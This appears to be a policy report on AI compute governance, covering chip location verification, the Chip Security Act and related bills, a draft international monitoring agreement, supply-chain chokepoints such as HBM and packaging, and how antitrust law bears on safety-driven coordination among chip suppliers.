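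On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS. The tool covers just over 100,000 accelerators. Even at $50,000 each, including networking, these would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre sales in the quarter to October. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to customers who refused.

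### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Congress may soon require location verification for chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That July, the White House endorsed exploring location verification in its AI Action Plan, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the bill unanimously in March 2026.

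The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, but would not necessarily require timing checks. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, July 2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timed signals from a landmark server. The department could therefore choose a system that relies mostly on paperwork.

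In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the committee's version, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections need only be "periodic". A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in time for the visit. The committee's text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, so if Congress passed it in December 2026, checks might not begin until the end of 2027.

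By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include all three bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

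| Bill | Main provision | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | Accelerator design and sales |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Accelerator sales |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines | Lithography and other equipment |

None of the three was law as of 4 December. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act. Instead of being banned from servicing restricted machines in China, ASML would have to get American permission. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling Scott's support "a significant endorsement".

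### An agreement to monitor factories and clusters

These bills would help the United States enforce its own rules, but an international agreement on AI would need checks that rival governments could trust. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China.

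Its limits on training are strict. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 would have broken the ban. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a piece of text), and V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The draft would work in roughly this order. Governments would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and move the chips to monitored sites. Inspectors would watch chip factories to make sure new accelerators went only to those sites, and would check what the large clusters were running. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient training.

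The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed below the cluster limit could hardly exceed the training limit before its hardware was out of date.

Factory inspectors could compare records from different suppliers, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Suppose memory makers ship a million HBM stacks to a packaging plant, each accelerator needs eight, and 3% of the stacks are lost to faults. The plant should produce

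1,000,000 × 0.97 / 8 ≈ 121,000 accelerators

If the plant reports only 110,000, inspectors will ask what happened to the other 11,000. The plant can't easily fake the comparison because it would need false records from a separate company, often in another country.

Even small errors would matter at the industry's current scale. Nvidia probably sells more than 8 million accelerators a year, so a 1% error could leave 80,000 unaccounted for, about 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Inspectors would therefore also need to look for unexplained electricity use and large buildings.

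The agreement uses every chokepoint in the supply chain, so it needs more cooperation than a registry or location checks. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would have to admit inspectors to their factories, and China would have to open its own, including those that supply Huawei. Inspectors would also have to identify the real customer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington research group CSIS, says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A perfect count at TSMC's factories would have included those chips without revealing who was buying them.

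No government is known to have adopted MIRI's draft. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that countries could first test some of the methods on export controls, to gain experience before they had to rely on the methods for a treaty.

### Which chokepoint is most useful for safety

Regulators need different chokepoints for counting AI chips and for stopping a country from making them. The table compares the main candidates. Its time figures are rough estimates of how long it would take for a Chinese alternative to be able to supply large numbers of competitive accelerators.

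| Chokepoint | Suppliers | Ease of counting | Uses outside AI | Time for a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One | Very easy: about 50 huge machines a year | Many, including phones and PCs | At least 5 years |
| Leading-edge logic | One main supplier, two smaller ones | Wafers are easy to count, working dies are not | Many | About 5 years |
| Advanced packaging | One main supplier, several smaller ones | Easy: one package per accelerator | Few | 1 to 3 years |
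| HBM | Three | Easy: a known number of stacks per accelerator | Few | 2 to 4 years |

Lithography is the best place to limit a country's future capacity. ASML's machines are too large to smuggle easily and need constant servicing. People close to China's EUV project told Reuters in 2025 that 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. But the number of machines is a poor guide to how many accelerators exist. One machine could support anywhere from zero accelerators a year, if it is used only for phone processors, to about 1.7 million, on the earlier assumptions of a million layers a year, 15 layers per wafer and 25 accelerators per wafer. Chinese factories have also made AI chips with older lithography machines, at higher cost.

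Logic manufacturing has a similar weakness, since the same TSMC line can make both phone chips and AI accelerators. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine customers' designs, which are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

Packaging and HBM are better for counting, because most of their output goes into AI accelerators. Packaging gives the most direct count of accelerators, but it is the easiest of the four to replace. Intel and Samsung already offer it, and Huawei is shipping accelerators with HBM, so someone in China can evidently package them. HBM has more suppliers to supervise, but it is hard to copy, as CXMT's low yields show.

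A registry would therefore work best if it compared packaging records with HBM deliveries. It would still miss accelerators that don't use HBM, such as Groq's original chips, which keep their data in memory on the logic die. Few developers would choose such chips to train a frontier model today, but strict monitoring of HBM would give developers a reason to try.

### Objections and replies

Better training methods steadily reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold weakens over time. At the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with requirements halving every eight months, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁴ after

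log₂(300) × 8 ≈ 66 months

Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to supervise many more companies and universities. Sastry and colleagues accept that narrow models with dangerous abilities may never need much computing power. They recommend reviewing the controls periodically and exempting small-scale computing. The leading developers also benefit from better methods and still need the most chips to stay ahead, so hardware controls can cover the most capable models for longer than they can cover any particular capability. The controls are therefore a way to gain several years, during which other safety measures would have to be put in place.

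Millions of accelerators are already in use around the world without any registry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. Data centres rarely have to replace chips, so these won't just wear out. The Foundation for American Innovation says a firmware update could let Nvidia locate chips it has already exported. The update would help locate chips held by honest owners, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

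New chips soon provide more computing power than the existing stock. Nvidia sells about 140,000 accelerators a week, and each generation is considerably faster than the last. If sales stay high, controls that start in 2027 would cover most of the world's AI computing power within a few years, although older chips without the controls could still train models as large as today's.

Chip suppliers have resisted tracking, and their expertise makes them hard to overrule. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing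 in writing, but Nvidia's tool makes his account believable.

Some of the resistance is about cost and delay rather than feasibility. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said honest customers there now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He would still adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. Because there are so few suppliers, a government can change most of the market by persuading only one or two companies. Nvidia announced its new requirement within two weeks of the Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres, and three days before Jensen Huang had to appear before the Senate.

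The most serious objection is that someone could abuse a chip-control system. A registry would show how much computing power every company and country has, which would interest spies and competitors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares location checks to the Clipper chip, part of a 1990s American plan to build government access into encrypted phones. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. Foreign customers have similar fears. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its chips, which Nvidia denied.

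Supporters answer that the Clipper chip gave officials access to private conversations, while a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the checks would extend an identity feature that modern accelerators already have and would not include a remote off switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more private version, in which the chip measures its own distance from the server and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

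These designs limit what a government learns today, but once accelerators must accept Nvidia's firmware and report regularly, a future government could order Nvidia to add an off switch and use it against a political opponent or an ally in a trade dispute. Sastry and colleagues call for legal and procedural safeguards on all such controls. Outside inspection of the software would also help. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can check what it does, but they still have to trust the firmware underneath it.

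## Whether competition policy and compute governance conflict

A government that wants to track AI chips would rather deal with three suppliers than thirty, while a competition authority would usually prefer more suppliers and lower prices in the same market. With more suppliers, safety inspectors would have more companies to watch, and a buyer turned away by one supplier would have more places to try.

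Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, researchers affiliated with the University of Cambridge, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that competition authorities had paid too little attention to computing power. They pointed to properties that also attract safety regulators to it. An authority can count chips and data centres, but it struggles to compare two companies' data or talent. It can also order a company to sell a data centre, whereas employees transferred to a rival could resign.

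The authority's chip count is useful only if it covers the right chips. Belfield and Hua's own figures put Intel's share of the GPU market at 62% and Nvidia's at 20%, evidently because they included graphics chips in ordinary PCs. Nvidia's share of AI accelerators alone is 86%.

In an earlier paper, *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined 14 ways for AI companies to cooperate on safety under EU law. They concluded that AI governance and competition law share goals such as preventing concentrations of power, and that companies can avoid many conflicts between the two by designing their cooperation carefully. They did not try to judge whether competition law helps or hinders AI governance overall.

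### The conflict, tool by tool

Inspectors visit factories and data centres, so the number of companies matters less than it seems. If SK hynix bought Micron, there would be one fewer company but the same memory factories in the same countries.

More chip designers would mean more security systems to build and check, but the added cost would be small. Even if five new designers each spent $10 million on firmware for location checks, more than ten times the estimate Avellar and Grunewald cited, the total would equal about an hour of Nvidia's revenue.

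| Tool | Effect on suppliers | Conflict with oversight | Would rules covering every supplier remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel enforcement | Same companies, lower prices | Very small | Yes |
| Merger control | Keeps existing companies separate | Very small, and it can help oversight | Yes |
| Breakups | More companies, same sites | Small | Yes, if regulators add up each customer's use |
| Subsidies for entrants | New companies and sites | Small in cooperating countries, large elsewhere | Only where the rules apply |
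| Access duties | Same companies, more customers | Direct | Mostly, if a public authority decides which buyers are too risky |

**Cartel enforcement** could affect safety only because a cartel restricts output, which might slow AI development. The effect would be small. The highest estimate for the DRAM cartel of 1998 to 2002 is that it cut industry output by 13.6%. Suppose a cartel cut the supply of AI hardware by that much. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, better methods would make up the loss in

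log₂(1/0.864) × 8 ≈ 1.7 months

The conspiracy alleged in the 2026 suit would, if anything, have increased the supply of accelerators, because it moved capacity to HBM.

**Merger control** can make oversight easier by blocking mergers between memory makers and packaging companies. Comparing HBM deliveries with packaging output is a much less reliable check if one company keeps both sets of records. Samsung is already in this position because it makes HBM and offers packaging.

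Merger control also works across borders. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023), an updated version of the earlier article, cites Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm. Nvidia offered to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found its promises inadequate, and American and British authorities also opposed the deal. One major authority can often stop a chip merger, because the companies can't easily leave one country out of a global business. This qualifies Akimitsu's claim that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps, since several authorities could, for example, stop ASML from buying a future rival.

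Computing power is easier to split up than most things AI companies own. Belfield suggests splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres. Inspectors would still have the same buildings to visit, but a customer could hide a large project by dividing it between the two companies. Suppose cloud companies must report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ could rent half from each company and stay below the limit at both. To catch this, a regulator would have to add up each customer's use across providers. It would need to do that even without a breakup, since developers can already rent from both Amazon and Microsoft.

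Subsidies can make oversight easier when the government paying them also wants to regulate, because it can require a new factory to join a chip registry as a condition of the money. According to Verfassungsblog, the European Chips Act, as proposed in 2022, allowed state aid to cover a chip factory's funding gap for the first time.

The conflict is much larger when a new supplier is outside the regulator's reach. If CXMT learns to make HBM in volume, the market will become less concentrated, but Chinese developers will have a source that American rules cannot cut off. Only an agreement with China could bring that supply under common safety rules.

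New suppliers could also make computing cheaper. If halving memory prices let developers install 31% more hardware, the extra computing would equal about three months of progress in training methods at the rate Epoch AI estimates. This would be a modest gain for the leading developers, but lower prices would also let more small groups buy hardware, which would give regulators more groups to watch.

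**Access duties** conflict most directly with safety rules, because a safety regulator might want a supplier to refuse a buyer that competition law requires it to serve. Belfield suggests that an authority could make a company give competitors access to chips or manufacturing equipment. American courts rarely order a company to deal with a rival, but EU law can require it when the rival cannot do without the product.

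*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists refusing to deal, exclusive contracts and tying as especially threatening to competition in AI. A dominant supplier that judged for itself which buyers were too risky could refuse to sell to a competitor and call the decision a safety measure. It would be better for a public authority to decide who is too dangerous to supply, with a right of appeal, and for the supplier to serve everyone else on fair terms.

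### When rivals ask buyers the same questions

Compute governance proposals ask suppliers to find out who is buying chips and what for. LitNews reported that in the 2026 memory suit, Judge Wise treated near-identical screening questions from three makers as support for an inference of conspiracy. Such checks work better when suppliers coordinate them closely, but that coordination also makes the suppliers look more like a cartel.

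| What suppliers do | Value for safety | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each writes its own questions | Catches some bad buyers, but they can try another supplier | Low |
| All agree on one form | Makes answers easy to compare | Moderate |
| They share the answers | Exposes buyers who give different accounts | High, because answers can reveal rivals' sales |
| They agree to refuse the same buyers | Leaves a bad buyer nowhere to go | Very high, because this is a group boycott |

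A supplier that fears a lawsuit might make its form different from its rivals', which would make the answers harder for inspectors to compare.

Better design can remove much of the danger that safety checks will help suppliers collude. A check requires the buyer's identity, the chips' destination and their intended use, but not prices. The regulator also needs to know the buyer's total orders across suppliers, but the supplier doesn't, so the buyer could report them directly to the government. The supplier would receive only a yes or no, which it could not use to estimate its rivals' sales.

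Memory makers may also be the wrong companies to do most of the screening. They sell HBM to a few well-known accelerator designers, while Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies deal with the many buyers further down the supply chain. Nvidia can set conditions for its own customers without an agreement with AMD or Google. Hua and Belfield recommend such unilateral action because Article 101 covers only agreements and concerted practices. Nvidia would still have to obey the rules on dominance, and a buyer it refused could go to a competitor.

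### Ways to make joint safety checks lawful

A government mandate is the simplest solution. If the US Commerce Department wrote the questions and required every supplier to ask them, identical forms would show only that the suppliers had obeyed the law. However, a mandate takes time to pass, and it would not excuse conduct it didn't require, such as suppliers comparing their customers' orders.

EU courts excuse anticompetitive conduct that national law compels, but not conduct that officials merely encourage. Relying on a foreign mandate is even riskier in American courts. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C exporters for fixing prices, and the exporters said Chinese law had required it. They lost at trial in 2013 and escaped liability only in 2021, when an appeals court dismissed the case out of respect for China's law. Samsung and SK hynix would take a similar risk if they coordinated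 at the South Korean government's request.

Companies can get some reassurance in advance by describing a plan to the US Justice Department and asking for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), an article by supporters of new legislation, objects that these procedures often take months and don't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Months of delay would matter less for chip suppliers than for laboratories responding to a new danger, because a vetting form changes less often than AI research does.

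A US law gives joint research some protection. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts must weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying projects, and that plaintiffs may recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Suppliers might use this law to develop a location check together. The law doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so it would not protect a joint refusal to sell.

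American law also makes it hard for companies to defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Chip suppliers would therefore do better to argue that a check prevents fraud or improves their products than to ask a court to weigh public safety against higher prices.

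**Article 101(3)** offers an exemption in the EU, and the companies must prove that they meet all four of its conditions:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is necessary to achieve that benefit.
4. The agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

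A common form might meet the first condition by reducing smuggling, but the companies would need evidence of how much. Hua and Belfield note a similar difficulty with agreements to withhold dangerous research, because the benefits of these agreements are harder to measure than lower emissions from cars. The third condition is a serious obstacle too, because a government list of banned buyers could achieve the same result without an agreement among suppliers. Refusing a few dangerous buyers would probably satisfy the fourth condition, but refusing every small cloud company might not.

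Companies can avoid needing the exemption by adopting an open technical standard. Hua and Belfield say such a standard usually falls outside Article 101(1) if competitors can take part, the process is transparent, everyone can use the standard on fair terms and members remain free to ignore it. Letting members ignore the standard makes it a weaker safety measure, because the least careful supplier is the most likely to do so.

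Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows competitors to work together under US government supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service, it lets the President approve voluntary agreements that may help national defence. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Participants sued for carrying out the agreement have a legal defence. This defence "falls short of absolute immunity", according to an analysis on Mondaq.

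The government already uses this power for nuclear fuel and weapons. The Justice Department has approved an updated nuclear fuel agreement among energy companies. Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, said such agreements let munitions suppliers "essentially collude" to solve supply problems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Both examples aim to increase supply. An agreement to keep chips from certain buyers would be a less familiar use, though preventing smuggling to a military rival is clearly linked to national defence. Suppliers could decline to join, and the legal defence would not protect Samsung from South Korean or European authorities.

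### A new exemption for AI safety

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give companies broader antitrust protection, letting them share information about specified AI security risks and agree to delay or limit AI development. Just Security supports the bill, citing cybersecurity as a precedent. The US agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption in 2015.

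The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would help chip suppliers cooperate in some ways but not others. Two suppliers could probably warn each other about a buyer that was secretly sending chips to a Chinese weapons project, but the information-sharing provision excludes boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. A separate provision protects agreements to limit AI training, but it doesn't mention refusing to sell hardware, so suppliers would have to persuade a court that it covers such refusals.

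Companies would also have to prove that they acted almost entirely for security reasons. Because the exemption is a defence, a company with an innocent safety agreement might still have to hand over documents before a court accepted that defence. This burden of proof protects buyers from companies that falsely claim a safety motive, but it leaves honest companies with much of the legal expense they wanted to avoid.

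The bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department before they coordinate limits, but they would not need its approval. It would also keep their notices from the public, so buyers might bear the cost of an agreement whose terms they could not see. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

AI developers have so far had more reason than chip suppliers to seek protection from antitrust law. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the same month that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, before further negotiations.

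FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

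Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal antitrust exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, but many wanted official guidance. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

For chip suppliers, a mandatory government form would solve the vetting problem with fewer drawbacks than an antitrust exemption. Exemptions make more sense for urgent cooperation that a government cannot describe in advance, such as a response to a newly discovered weakness in several companies' chips.

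### Concentration as an asset or a danger

Supporters of hardware controls can argue that concentration gives society time to prepare for more dangerous AI. A buyer refused by one supplier will try the next, so the least careful supplier can undo everyone else's checks. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance in a given year of letting a large shipment reach a dangerous buyer. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one does so is

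1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With six suppliers, it rises to 26%.

AI models provide a parallel. Just Security points out that if several American companies release similar models, a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one to train its own model on the outputs. The article quotes testimony that such training has helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A few closely supervised suppliers might preserve a longer lead, which could give safety researchers time to test models and develop safeguards.

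But the supplier calculation leaves out how many chips each lapse exposes. If six equal suppliers divide the market, one careless supplier exposes about a sixth of all chips, while a careless monopolist could expose all of them. The average share exposed is 5% in both cases, so extra suppliers make matters worse mainly if a small share of the world's chips is enough to cause serious harm.

Critics of concentration worry about supplier failures as well as high prices. Akimitsu cites research showing that natural disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the input is specialised and hard to replace. Having three HBM makers offers less protection than it seems, because Samsung and SK hynix together had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A war or disaster affecting both companies' South Korean factories could stop most of the world's supply.

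Concentration also gives a few companies political power. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that an unregulated AI oligopoly would harm the economy, national security and political life. The OECD finds that companies across the AI supply chain increasingly own stakes in one another, so even separate companies may share interests.

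More companies would not necessarily spread power among more countries. Akimitsu estimates a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, well below the level US agencies consider high. But most of those models come from the United States and China, so the rest of the world can still depend on two governments even when a dozen companies compete.

Advocates of competition policy and of compute governance can both support rules that apply to every supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer regulating in advance to bringing antitrust cases after the damage is done, and chip registries are also a form of advance regulation. Even someone who thinks concentration is useful for safety has little reason to protect existing companies from competitors that accept the same rules.

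The remaining disagreement depends partly on how much computing power has to be diverted before it becomes dangerous. DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 accelerators, so even a small diversion can be enough to train a capable model. But if the most serious risks come only from models that need hundreds of thousands of accelerators, regulators can tolerate more suppliers and a few mistakes.

How long the present concentration will last also matters. If Chinese companies can make competitive HBM and accelerators by 2030 whatever other governments do, protecting today's suppliers would improve safety only briefly, and buyers would pay high prices until then. If they take longer, concentration is more useful for safety, but its political dangers also last longer.

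The two sides also disagree about how much dominant suppliers will cooperate. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement under government pressure, so the requirement is weak evidence that a dominant supplier would take such steps voluntarily.

Governments may also use their control over chips for purposes other than safety. When the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, officials may have thought the security risk was manageable, but the government also stood to earn tariff revenue from the sales. Relying on concentrated supply to make AI safer therefore means trusting the governments that control it, as well as the companies.
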